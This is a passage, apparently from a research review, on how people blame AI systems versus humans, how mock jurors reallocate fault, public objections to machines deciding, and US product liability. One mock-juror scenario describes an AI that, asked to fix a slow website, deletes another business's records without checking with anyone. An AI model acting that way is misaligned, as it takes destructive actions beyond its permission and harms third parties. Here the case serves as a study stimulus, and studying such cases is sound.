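Existing experiments with four groups are far smaller. Swiderska and Küster's animations had about 32 viewers per group. With the same standard deviation of 1.5, groups of that size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between differences only if it is at least about 1.5 points. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* split about 195 people into four groups, which judged either a human or an AI that either acted or did nothing. People judged the AI's conduct less moral than the human's (53 against 62), and that gap did not depend on whether the agent acted. But the confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of about 28 points, so the experiment would probably have missed any difference between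 differences smaller than 22 points.

If the person difference is close to the six points found for the child's broken arm and the machine difference is only one or two, an experiment with far fewer than 3,136 people would show that people care less about choice when they judge machines. It is harder to tell whether the machine difference is zero or merely small, and so whether people judge machines by the harm alone or also give some weight to choice. Detecting a machine difference of 0.3 points would take 392 people in each of the two machine groups.

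To test whether the makers' role matters, a study would need one more group of participants, who would read that the company knew how often the steering motor failed and fitted it anyway. If people blame that company as much as one whose program chose to steer onto the pavement, they are probably angry that the makers knowingly accepted the danger, whether or not the car made a choice.

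## Who is blamed when a machine decides, and who can be made to pay

When a self-driving car breaks a pedestrian's leg, the company can pay him but the car cannot. It therefore matters to him whether people who blame the car blame the company less or just as much. If they blame the company less, he may get less money, and Véliz was right to worry that people who blame algorithms let the makers escape responsibility.

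### Dividing blame or adding to it

Whom people blame depends partly on how researchers ask the question. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, told 101 people about an AI that shows violent videos to a three-year-old. The study called it just "the AI" or "the algorithm" for some participants, but told others that it was named Tony, could make intentional decisions and liked to play the guitar. Participants then divided 100% of the responsibility among five parties.

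| Party | Plain AI | Humanlike AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| Company's AI management team | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Programmer | 22.5% | 25.4% |
| Company | 29.5% | 23.2% |
| Government | 11.2% | 11.1% |

The AI's share nearly doubled and the company's fell by about six points. The evidence for both changes is weak, because Joo used one-tailed tests, which gave p-values of .04 and .045. The usual two-tailed tests would have given about .08 and .09. An earlier study of 180 people makes the result more believable, because those who saw more of a mind in an AI also gave the company a smaller share.

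In another of Joo's experiments, 163 people rated each party's fault separately, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). People again blamed a humanlike AI more than a plain one (3.03 against 2.36), but this time they did not blame the company less. The company's rating was 6.04 with the humanlike AI and 5.63 with the plain one, a difference that could be due to chance.

These results are compatible, because a party's share is its own blame divided by everybody's:

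share of the company = blame of the company / total blame of all parties

If we count a rating of 1 as no blame, the company received 4.63 of 14.79 blame points (31.3%) when the AI was plain and 5.04 of 16.43 (30.7%) when the AI was humanlike. People blamed the company slightly more when the AI was humanlike, but the company's share of the total blame fell.

Separate ratings, like those in the experiments by McManus and colleagues, better show how people feel about each party. But compensation works like a fixed total. A victim who has lost $100,000 cannot collect $150,000 just because more parties were at fault, and American jurors often have to express fault in percentages that add up to 100. Joo's use of a fixed total is therefore fairly close to what happens in court, even though it looks like an artificial way to measure people's feelings.

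When people rate each party's blame separately, there is little sign that blaming the machine more leads them to blame its developer or user less. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 people. In the first, an AI rejects a job applicant. In the other two, it classes a hospital patient as non-urgent. Participants rated from 0 to 6 how much they blamed the AI, its developer and its user (the employer or hospital), and explained their rating of the AI. Those whose explanations stressed the AI's own part blamed it about 1.8 points more than the rest did. They also blamed the developer 0.3 points more, and the user about the same. However, participants were not randomly assigned to think this way, so some may simply have been more inclined to blame anyone.

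People in these studies also blamed a machine's makers and users for its choice. Taylor lost the same job in every version of the first story, but in one version the AI explained that it had rejected her because she was a woman. This explanation increased blame of the developer and the user but barely changed blame of the AI. When a patient died instead of receiving treatment, blame rose most for the hospital. Lima and colleagues suggest that people blame each party for what it controls, so they blame the developer for how the system reasons and the user for where it is used. *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm?* (2023), from the same group, reports that people hold both developers and users legally responsible but expect developers to pay more.

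### When a person shares the controls

Many automated cars still need a person who can take over, which gives observers someone else to blame. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) described cars with two drivers, each either a human or a machine, with one driving and the other watching, ready to intervene. In one kind of crash, the first driver was on a safe course and the second swerved into a pedestrian. In the other, the first driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second failed to swerve away. In the first study, 786 people rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

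When only one driver had made a mistake, people blamed that driver. A mistake added about 64 points to a driver's blame rating. Being human rather than a machine added only two points, a difference that was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. When both drivers had made a mistake, people's blame ratings were 17 points higher for the human than for the machine.

The gap seems to come from leniency toward the machine rather than extra harshness toward the human. The machine behaved the same way each time, but its average rating was 68 when its partner was another machine, 57 when it drove and a human watched, and 53 when a human drove and it watched. Participants rated each driver on a separate scale, so a higher rating for the human did not require a lower one for the machine. In a second study, a machine that was the only driver averaged 76, compared with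 60 and 49 for machines that shared control with a human.

Awad and colleagues see the same pattern in the reaction to Elaine Herzberg's death, when the press focused on the distracted operator. They worry that juries would not hold carmakers liable in such cases, which would leave carmakers little reason to improve their cars. Before the 1960s, people similarly blamed crashes on bad driving, and manufacturers had little liability for injured occupants. Manufacturers did not build cars that protected people in a crash until regulation made them do so.

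That worry may be overstated. The largest and most representative of the five studies showed 2,000 Americans what looked like newspaper reports of crashes in which the human and machine drivers had both erred. Participants blamed the human more, but only by 2.6 points out of 100. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it probably wouldn't change many verdicts.

In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021), people blamed automated cars more than human drivers for the same mistakes. This seems to be the opposite result, but each of these cars had only one driver, either a human or a machine. People may judge a machine harshly when it acts alone but shift blame to a human when one is also involved. The bank-lending teams that Nyilasy and colleagues studied fit this idea too, although people judged the human more responsible beside an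 AI, whereas in cars with both a human and a machine driver they judged the machine less responsible.

In Franklin and colleagues' second study, 317 people thought an automated car more likely than a human driver to make a mistake in the situations described, so an expectation of better driving does not explain why they judged a lone machine harshly. They may still have held it to a higher standard. Blame for both kinds of driver averaged 73 out of 100 for mistakes in simple situations and 47 in complex ones. This fits the path model of blame, since mistakes in simple situations are easier to prevent. Neither team compared a machine that malfunctioned with one that made a decision, so the results could apply to both.

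### Getting away with it

If people are more lenient toward someone who acts through a machine, a wrongdoer might use one to avoid punishment. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) tested this with real money and 149 participants at a German university. Each participant solved ten logic puzzles and then chose whether to rely on their own answers or delegate to a substitute. The substitute was another participant for about half of them and, for the rest, an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. One of the ten answers was picked at random, and if it was wrong, a third person missed out on a payment. That person could raise or lower the first participant's earnings by up to €4, and chose the amount for each possible outcome in advance.

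| Who gave the wrong answer | Average change to the participant's earnings |
|---|---|
| The participant, who could have used a human | +€0.73 |
| The human substitute | +€0.83 |
| The participant, who could have used a machine | +€0.85 |
| The machine substitute | +€1.30 |

When the answer was wrong, people who had delegated to a machine did about 44 cents better than if they had answered themselves (p = .041). Delegating to a human gained them only 10 cents, which could be chance. Feier and colleagues conclude that a machine can help people evade punishment, but they did not test whether the 44-cent gain was reliably larger than the 10-cent gain. It may not be, even though only the larger gain was significant. Participants were also rewarded on average in every case, so delegating to a machine mostly increased their reward rather than reducing a punishment. When the answer was right, delegating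 made no significant difference.

Participants did not exploit the machine much either. About 56% delegated to it and 46% to a human, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who thought they had done badly on the puzzles were the most likely to delegate. The algorithm's wrong answers were also closer to malfunctions than to decisions, because its purpose was to solve the puzzles. Someone who gives a machine the choice of whether to harm people might not get the same leniency.

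People seem to be held more responsible for a selfish act when they followed a machine's advice than when they followed a person's. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), observers divided responsibility between the adviser and the person who had followed advice to act selfishly, on a scale where higher scores put more of it on the adviser. The average was 37.8 for a human adviser and 35.7 for an AI. The gap is tiny, and the punishments observers imposed did not follow the same pattern. What people say about responsibility may therefore be a poor guide to whom they will punish.

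### Jurors who may not blame the machine

A court cannot order an AI to pay, because an AI is not a legal person. Nguyen and colleagues, whose mock jurors provided the earlier test of the path model, studied what happens to the blame that jurors would have put on the AI. Their 199 participants first learned a simplified legal definition of fault. An act counted as fault only if a reasonably careful party would not have done it, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and that kind of harm was foreseeable. Each juror then judged two of four cases. In every case, the victim lost $100,000 and sued both the person who used the AI and the company that developed and deployed it.

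| Case | What happened | Judgments that gave the AI some fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan makes fake recordings of an influencer crying for help, one of them with AI. A scammer plays a recording to her husband, who pays a ransom. | 16% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man follows an AI's diet and a friend's advice to fast, ignores the AI's warning about kidney disease, and damages his kidneys. | 10% |
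| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel. The AI later reproduces long passages for strangers, and the publisher cancels the book. | 40% |
| Data loss | A restaurant owner asks an AI to fix a slow website. It deletes a neighbouring business's records to free up space. | 37% |

In the first phase, jurors could divide fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI itself. Of the 190 jurors who passed the comprehension checks for both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one case. One juror, who assigned 65% of the fault to the AI that deleted the records, complained that it had not checked with anyone first. Another gave the AI 20% of the fault for the leaked novel but thought the deployer was responsible for teaching it better.

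The last two cases resemble a malfunction and a decision. The leak was a malfunction in the sense that the company had not meant its AI to repeat what users uploaded. The deletion was more like a decision, because the AI found the server full, assumed that old orders no longer mattered and selected them for deletion. Jurors were about equally likely to blame the AI in both cases. The cases differ in too many other ways to test whether people blame a machine mainly when it chooses, but the result does not support that idea. Jurors who saw more agency in AI also did not assign it much more fault (the correlation was 0.12, which could be chance), although they were rating the systems they use every day, not the ones in the cases.

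In the second phase, Nguyen and colleagues told the jurors that the AI was not a legal person and could bear no fault, and asked them to divide the 100% again. Three jurors had first divided the fault for the leaked manuscript identically, giving 10% to the author, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the editor who used the AI and 15% to the AI. In the second phase, they handled the AI's 15% quite differently.

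| Juror | Author (victim) | Deployer | Editor (user) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Second | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The first gave all of it to the deployer. The second kept the other three parties' shares in the same proportions as before and scaled them up to total 100%. The third cut the deployer's share and increased both of the others' shares, including that of the author whose novel had leaked.

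Whether the second juror shifted blame onto the victim depends on who should take on the AI's share of the fault. If an AI is like an employee, the deployer, as its employer, should take all of it, and the victim's two extra points are unjust. By this measure, some of the AI's fault went to someone other than the deployer in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, or 73%. It went to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. If an AI is instead like a bankrupt defendant, American courts would usually divide its share among the other parties in proportion to their own, as the second juror did. By that measure, some of the deployer's portion went to others in only 26 of 95 judgments, or 27%. Nguyen and colleagues left out the two judgments that had put all the fault on the AI, because the other parties had no shares from which to work out the proportions.

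The 27% is better evidence that jurors turned against the user or the victim, since the larger figure includes people who only rescaled their answers. Even the 27% may be a little high, because the experiment had no group that answered the same question twice, and some of these jurors may have changed their minds for other reasons. The jurors all had university degrees, and they decided after reading a paragraph, without hearing from lawyers or talking to other jurors.

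### What the shift costs a victim

Most American states follow comparative negligence, which reduces victims' compensation by their own share of fault. The author could recover up to $90,000 of his $100,000 under the first juror's verdict and up to $75,000 under the third's. He would lose more if the editor had no money. Where each defendant owes only its own share, the deployer would pay $55,000 under the first verdict and $30,000 under the third.

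A few jurisdictions, including Maryland, still apply contributory negligence, under which victims recover nothing if they are even slightly at fault. Suppose a juror first assigns 0% of the fault to the victim, 45% to the deployer, 40% to the user and 15% to the AI, and then has to reassign the AI's share.

| What the juror does with the AI's 15% | Victim's fault | Compensation under comparative negligence | Compensation under contributory negligence |
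|---|---|---|---|
| Gives it all to the deployer | 0% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Scales up the other shares | 0% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Gives 10 points to the deployer and 5 to the victim | 5% | $95,000 | $0 |

Five percentage points of fault reduce the victim's recovery by $5,000 under comparative negligence, but eliminate it under contributory negligence. Scaling up the shares of fault proportionally cannot hurt a blameless victim, because a share of zero stays at zero. The 73% figure therefore greatly overstates the danger under contributory negligence. Of the 13 in 95 jurors who gave the victim more than a proportional share, only those who had initially thought the victim blameless are a concern, because a victim who already had some fault would have received nothing anyway.

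Jurors rarely rescued such victims, even after learning what the percentages meant. In the third phase, a calculator showed them how much money would change hands, and about two-thirds of them learned of a rule with a sharp cut-off. In that group, 10 of 258 judgments crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had learned only about gradual rules. Under contributory negligence, one juror cut the author's fault from 20% to zero, explaining that the author could not have foreseen what the editor would do. Another, told that victims get nothing if their fault reaches 50%, reduced the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons as before.

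Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI, which would let the victim collect the full award from any defendant at fault. Under the third juror's verdict, the author could get $75,000 from the deployer even if the editor had no money. Since jurors rarely adjusted their findings to suit the rule, the researchers think few would invent fault to make a rich company pay. But the proposal would not help the victims in the 23 judgments where the AI's fault went to the victim alone.

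### What two new laws change

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed someone may not defend themselves by saying that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They may still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at fault.

This stops a company from leaving part of the blame with a party that cannot pay. Part of the responsibility gap remains, because a company can still argue, much as Matthias did, that nobody could have foreseen what a learning system would do.

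The law would probably not stop the shift that Nguyen and colleagues found. In the data-loss case, the deployer could not tell a California jury that its AI had acted alone. But it could point out that the victim had ignored two emails recommending backups, and that the restaurant owner had handed over the password without mentioning that another business's files were on the server. The law allows such arguments about other people's fault, and they invite jurors to move the AI's share to the user and the victim. The mock jurors had learned that the AI could bear no fault at all, a stronger instruction than anything in the bill, and many still moved its share away from the deployer. California victims have less to lose than those in Maryland, because California's supreme court replaced contributory negligence with comparative negligence in 1975.

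Colorado's rule deals more directly with how to divide fault, but it covers far fewer cases. A law passed in May 2026, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, divides responsibility between the developers and deployers of automated decision systems in proportion to each one's fault. It applies only to lawsuits under the state's antidiscrimination law over important decisions that such a system materially influenced, so it would not cover any of Nguyen's four cases. In the cases it does cover, the victim is someone like Taylor, who has usually only applied for a job, and jurors would have little reason to blame her. They could still shift fault between the company that wrote the software and the employer that used it, and the rule does not specify which of them should bear the machine's share.

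Courts already have a way to stop the shift when the wrongdoer is an employee. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a 2021 Pennsylvania case, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64% put the employer over the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. If courts treated an AI the same way, any fault jurors assigned to it would be added to the deployer's share. But jurors sometimes blame an AI that did nothing wrong. In the fake kidnapping case, nobody could show that the scammer had used the recording made with AI, yet 16% of judgments gave the AI some fault. Under this rule, the deployer would have had to pay for that fault.

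## Whether people object to machines deciding at all

A juror who blames an AI that did nothing wrong may simply dislike that a machine was involved. Objecting to a machine making a decision is different from being angry about the result. Suppose a program decides that surgeons should operate on an injured child, and the child recovers. The parents might still resent that no doctor made the decision. If a doctor had ordered the operation and a surgical robot had malfunctioned during it, the parents would be angry about the harm, but they could not complain that a machine had decided to operate.

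People who object to machines deciding at all would judge machine decisions more harshly than malfunctions. Only this objection explains why anyone would resent a decision that turned out well. It is close to Eggert's argument that handing a moral decision to an algorithm may be wrong in itself.

### Who should make the decision

*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies of people in the United States and Canada. In most of the studies, each participant read about either a human or a machine with the power to make a life-and-death decision. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 whether it was appropriate for the human or machine to make such decisions, whether it should be the one to make them, and whether it "should be forbidden" from making them. The researchers reversed the last rating and averaged the three to measure how permissible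 people found it for the human or machine to make these decisions. Each study in this table had about 240 participants.

| Decision | Outcome in the story | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | Not given | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to release prisoners on parole | Not given | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Whether to operate on a paralysed child | The child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
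| Whether to fire a missile at a terrorist | The terrorist survives and four children die | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Whether to operate on a paralysed child | The child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

People rated the machine lower every time, even when the child recovered. Another study, with 485 people, varied the outcome of the missile strike. People found it more acceptable for either a colonel or a computer to have made the decision when the missile killed the terrorist and only slightly injured a few bystanders. But they still rated the colonel much higher than the computer (3.53 against 1.90 across both outcomes), and the gap did not depend significantly on the outcome.

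However, one good outcome is weak evidence that the program decides well. Participants rated whether it should make "these decisions", so they could be glad that the child recovered and still expect the program to make a fatal mistake with the next patient.

Another of the studies deals with this problem by giving success rates. In it, 201 people chose whether a doctor or a program should make the decision about surgery. When both had a success rate of 75%, only 7% of people chose the program. People who cared only about results would have been indifferent, so this is good evidence of an objection that has nothing to do with errors. But when the program's success rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, 72% chose the program. Most people will apparently drop the objection if the machine is clearly better, although the other 28% still preferred the doctor, whose decisions went wrong five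 times as often.

The program's advantage mattered less when people could not compare it directly with the doctor. When each participant rated only the program or only the doctor, a higher success rate did not significantly raise the ratings. People found a program with a 95% success rate slightly less acceptable (2.63) than a doctor with a 75% rate (2.94), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

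People were much more willing to let the program advise than decide. When Bigman and Gray offered 100 people three options, 64 chose a doctor who would hear the program's recommendation first, 32 chose a doctor alone and four chose the program alone. Most people therefore objected to the program having the final say, but only about a third wanted to exclude it.

According to the researchers, people object because they think a moral decision requires a mind that can both think and feel. In the parole study, participants rated the computer 2.73 out of 5 for agency (the ability to think) and 1.20 for experience (the ability to feel), compared with 3.88 and 3.70 for a human committee. In a statistical model, the difference in agency accounted for about half of the gap in permissibility, and the difference in experience for about a tenth. In the stories where children died, experience accounted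 for more of the gap than agency, but when the child recovered, only agency had a significant effect. The studies therefore suggest that perceived mind matters, but they don't settle whether agency or experience matters more.

These are correlations, and the one attempt to make the machine seem to have more of a mind had little success. The researchers gave the program an expressive voice and had it describe its emotions. This raised ratings of how much it could feel from 1.14 to 1.95, but ratings of how permissible it was to let the program decide rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, which could be chance. The researchers suspect that a machine with feelings also unnerves people.

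If the explanation is right, people here objected to machines making decisions partly because the machines seemed to understand too little. Kneer and Stuart found that people blamed a robot more when it seemed to understand more. A car that seemed to have more of a mind might therefore seem fitter to make decisions but also more blameworthy when it made a bad one.

### A drone strike that puts a child at risk

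People who do not want a machine to make a decision may still approve of what it decides. Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz studied this in *AI in the Sky*, using a story based on the film *Eye in the Sky*. In the story, a missile could kill terrorists who are preparing a suicide bombing, but the blast would endanger a child. Military and legal commanders have approved the strike. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI then either launches the missile or cancels the strike.

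In two of the three studies, participants said what the pilot or machine should do before they learned what it did. About 83% wanted the pilot to launch, 83% wanted the AI to, and 80% wanted the drone to. Participants apparently applied the same norm to all three.

People judged the pilot and the machines differently after the decision. In the first study, which recruited 720 people, 26% thought the pilot was wrong to cancel and 15% thought he was wrong to launch. For the machines, 20% thought it was wrong to cancel and 28% thought it was wrong to launch. People also blamed the pilot more for cancelling than for launching, but blamed the machines about equally for either. On a scale from 0 to 100, the extra blame for cancelling was about 14 points larger for the pilot than for the machines. In a second study with 549 people, this difference was about 19 points.

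Malle and colleagues think the difference comes from which justifications people accept. A pilot's commanders have approved the launch, which gives him an excuse if he launches and the child dies, but makes it harder for him to justify cancelling. People may see a machine as outside the chain of command, so that the commanders' approval doesn't affect how they judge it for launching or cancelling.

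The third study tested this by changing how independent the pilot and the drone seemed. When the commanders gave the pilot full authority to decide, he received only 8.5 points more blame for cancelling than for launching, compared with over 20 points for an ordinary pilot. When the story called the drone "autonomous" only once, the difference between drone and pilot was no longer significant. Both results are in the predicted direction, but the evidence is tentative because the change for the pilot was only close to significant.

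In the bank-hacking experiments, people blamed an AI that obeyed an order much less than they blamed a human who did, which seems to contradict this account. An approved military order might excuse a person, but an order to rob a bank does not, so people may accept obedience as an excuse for humans only when the order is legitimate.

The figures for launching are the closest these studies come to showing that people resent a good decision when a machine makes it. Most people in the later studies wanted the missile launched, yet in the first study nearly twice as many condemned a machine for launching it as condemned the pilot. The level of resentment is uncertain because the researchers excluded anyone who rejected the idea that a machine could make a moral decision, which removed 29% of the people who judged the AI and 51% of those who judged the drone. Most of the excluded people had assigned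 the machine little or no blame, often because they saw it as "merely programmed", but they might also have said that no machine should be in charge of a missile.

Another experiment found no such resentment. *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (Scheutz and Malle) uses a version of the mine-train dilemma in which the single miner's body slows the train and so saves the other four. The 199 participants judged the robot much as they judged the repairman, although people who object to a machine deciding who dies should also object to it using a man's body to slow a train. Overall, 36% thought it was wrong to divert the train and 16% thought it was wrong not to. Each group had only about 50 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

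### Rating the crash and rating the driver

In *Is Society Ready for A.I. Ethical Decision Making?*, Caro-Burnett and Kaneko (2021) found that whether people appear to object to machines making decisions depends on how researchers ask. They used both an indirect and a direct method with the same 529 people, most of them university students in Asia and South America.

For the indirect method, participants watched animations of a car that could not avoid a crash. The car changed lanes to save one group of pedestrians and hit another. The groups varied at random in size and in whether they contained children, adults or elderly people. Participants rated the driver's decision from one star (total disagreement) to five stars (total agreement). Some were told that the driver was human, some that it was an AI, and others judged both kinds. Since the crashes were the same on average, lower ratings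 for the AI would have shown a bias against it. The AI scored 0.10 stars higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

For the direct method, participants rated their agreement with a single statement. One version was "It is acceptable that autonomous cars are allowed to make ethical decisions", and another said the same of experienced drivers. Agreement was 0.66 stars lower for the cars, so the same people who had shown no bias when judging crashes now seemed averse to AI.

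The researchers suspected that people answer a direct question partly by guessing what society thinks. They therefore asked some participants for their personal opinion "regardless of what society may think", and others for society's opinion regardless of their own.

| Whose opinion the statement asked for | How much lower agreement was for cars than for drivers |
|---|---|
| Not specified | 0.80 stars |
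| The participant's own | 0.38 stars |
| Society's | 0.82 stars |

To estimate how much people rely on society's opinion, the researchers treated the answer to the unspecified question as a mixture:

answer = (1 − λ) × own opinion + λ × society's opinion

Here λ is the weight on society's opinion. The unspecified gap is 0.42 stars larger than the personal gap, and society's gap is 0.44 stars larger than the personal gap, so λ is 0.42 / 0.44, or about 0.96. Taken literally, this means people who answered the general question were almost entirely reporting what they thought others believed.

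That conclusion is too strong. The calculation assumes that the extra words did not affect answers about human drivers. If people agree more with any statement when asked for their own opinion, some of the 0.42 stars is unrelated to AI. Even when asked for their own opinion, people were less willing to let cars make ethical decisions.

A simpler explanation for the conflict is that the two methods measure different things. Someone who thinks no car should choose between pedestrians can still agree that a car forced to choose should hit one person rather than three. The star ratings show whether people approve of a decision, while the direct statements show whether they accept the decision-maker. Bigman and Gray asked only about the decision-maker, so their results and the star ratings could both be right. If so, a carmaker could program decisions that nearly everyone agrees with and still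 meet opposition to letting the car make them.

How a government introduces the technology may also affect people's reactions. In a second experiment with 563 people, some voted in a mock referendum on letting cars make ethical decisions, which always passed. Voting raised ratings of the AI's decisions by 0.28 stars in Japan and the United States but lowered them by 0.22 in Bolivia and India. Caro-Burnett and Kaneko attribute this contrast to trust in government, though four countries are too few to rule out other differences between the countries.

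### What people tell pollsters

Recent polls show wide opposition to letting machines decide to kill. The *National Tracking Poll* (2026), commissioned by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), surveyed 2,200 American adults in March 2026. Of these, 57% disagreed that armies at war should ever let AI weapons "decide on their own when to take a human life", with no person making the final choice, while 29% agreed and the rest were unsure.

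People's answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2026 Fox News poll of voters, 93% said that a human should have to make the final decision on a strike that could kill people, and 7% would leave it to AI alone. Yet about four in ten were comfortable with the military using autonomous weapons. Many in that group must have been imagining weapons that still need a person's approval.

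People could give all these answers just because they expect AI to make mistakes. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, reports separate survey results on principle and reliability. In the survey, 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, and 75% said AI is not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. At least 54% must therefore have held both views, but the survey cannot show how many of them would still want a human to decide if AI became reliable.

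*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) measured the objection in principle more directly. In a January 2026 Ipsos survey, 9,000 people in nine countries rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. The lowest-rated use in every country was a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units "without human intervention". Even so, its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89.

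The survey also asked how strongly people agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate basic ethical norms, and that using them is morally unacceptable. None of these statements is about errors. People who agreed with them more strongly were less supportive of the fully autonomous system, but belief in the general benefits of AI predicted support about four times as strongly. Agreement with the statements had almost no relation to support for the six uses taken together. The objection in principle therefore seems real, but limited to a narrow range of uses.

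*Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka) reports an experiment that separated objections to machines deciding from concern about their errors by varying what people were told about the risk of error. In June 2022, 999 Americans read about a commander who could attack insurgents with either a drone that a human pilot controlled remotely or one that selected its own target. When they were told nothing about the risk, only 7% preferred the autonomous drone. The reported odds ratios imply that this rose to roughly 13% when both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, and to about 60% when the autonomous drone was slightly less likely to. A much larger advantage in accuracy added little more.

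Fear of error therefore explains much of the opposition, as it did when Bigman and Gray's participants chose between a doctor and a program. But most people still rejected the autonomous drone when the risks were equal, and a large minority rejected it even when it was safer. Worries about a responsibility gap do not seem to explain this. Most people in a related survey thought it would be harder to hold someone responsible for deaths that an autonomous drone caused, but this belief did not predict which drone they preferred. Telling people that officers would be accountable for unlawful killings made no significant difference either.

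*Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues) reports that information about risk had similar effects in an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Opinion also depends on what rivals do. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll in which 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it, but opinion shifted when the question supposed that another country was building them. Another country's weapons program should not change the mind of someone who thinks it is always wrong for a machine to decide to kill.

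Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, registered a trial in May that should measure the objection more precisely by testing how much better than humans an autonomous weapon or an AI judge would have to perform before people would support using it. Answers can range from accepting a machine that is only as good as a human, which shows no objection to its deciding, to refusing even a perfect one, which shows an objection on principle.

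Outside war, people are also reluctant to let AI have the final say. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 American adults in July and August 2026, which used quotas and weighting to match the population. Fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI have the last word on who is hired, gets a loan, enters college, leaves prison on parole or is treated first. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% did not want AI involved at all. More people would let AI assist than decide, including 34% for hiring and 26% for parole. These are all decisions about people, and respondents might be happier to let an AI agent make decisions on their behalf, such as which flight to book.

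Using AI more has not made Americans trust it more. According to Rutgers, the share who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in summer 2026, while confidence that AI would act in the public interest stayed at about 46%. The parties reversed positions, with confidence falling from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rising from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found in March that Americans were using AI more while their views of it worsened. Daily use does not seem to reassure people much either, since 48% of daily users in the Rutgers survey were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults.

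## How liability law separates a faulty product from a harmful design choice

Product liability law compensates people for harm, not for resentment that a machine made the decision. What a victim has to prove depends on what was wrong with the product. A car whose brakes fail and a car that selects a path that hits a pedestrian usually fall into different legal categories, and the victim of the failed brakes has the easier case. But if the pedestrian can show that the company knowingly accepted the danger, an American jury may award punitive damages as well as compensation.

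### Three ways to prove a defect in the United States

American product liability law is mostly state law, and the states differ. The most influential summary is the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), from the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and professors. Courts can choose whether to adopt its rules.

Under section 2, a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, and the maker is liable even if it took every possible care. A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and not using that design made the product unreasonably dangerous. Section 3 lets a court infer a defect even if the victim cannot say exactly what went wrong. The accident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and it must not have resulted solely from something else,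 such as bad maintenance.

Suppose a new car's brakes fail at a red light and it hits a pedestrian. An engineer examines the brake line and finds a seal weaker than the specification requires. The weak seal is a manufacturing defect, however carefully the factory inspects its seals. If a fire has destroyed the brake line, the pedestrian can rely on section 3 without identifying the faulty seal, because a new car's brakes do not ordinarily fail. He may still have to rule out a mechanic's mistake.

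Suppose a truck pulls out in front of a driverless car, which swerves onto the pavement and hits a pedestrian. Every car in the fleet runs the same program and would have done the same thing, so this car did not depart from its design. The pedestrian has to challenge the design itself by showing what the program should have done. Braking in the lane might have spared him and killed the passenger, so his expert has to show that another program would have been safer in general, not just for him.

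In the Uber case, Volvo's simulations come close to what such an expert would want, because they tested the emergency braking that Uber had switched off. Few victims will be able to point to an alternative design that already exists. For a trained system, the alternative may be a different set of training examples or a heavier penalty during training for hitting pedestrians, and retraining the system may be the only way to find out what difference that would have made.

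Section 3 seldom helps with the swerve, because careful drivers in sound cars also hit people when trucks pull out. It might help if the car had driven onto the pavement on a clear day with nothing in its way. Even if the program had selected that path exactly as it was trained to, a court could still infer a defect, much as it would for failed brakes, because the inference depends on how strange the accident looks from outside.

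Software also makes the two kinds of defect harder to tell apart. If one car receives a corrupted copy of the program, that car departs from its design, as the car with the weak seal did. A typing error that reaches every car is harder to classify, since nobody intended it but every unit shares it. On Floridi and colleagues' view that software cannot dysfunction, the error would be a design defect. That label would hardly weaken the victim's case, because the safer alternative is the same program without the error. The program that swerved is harder to challenge because nobody can point to an obviously correct version of it.

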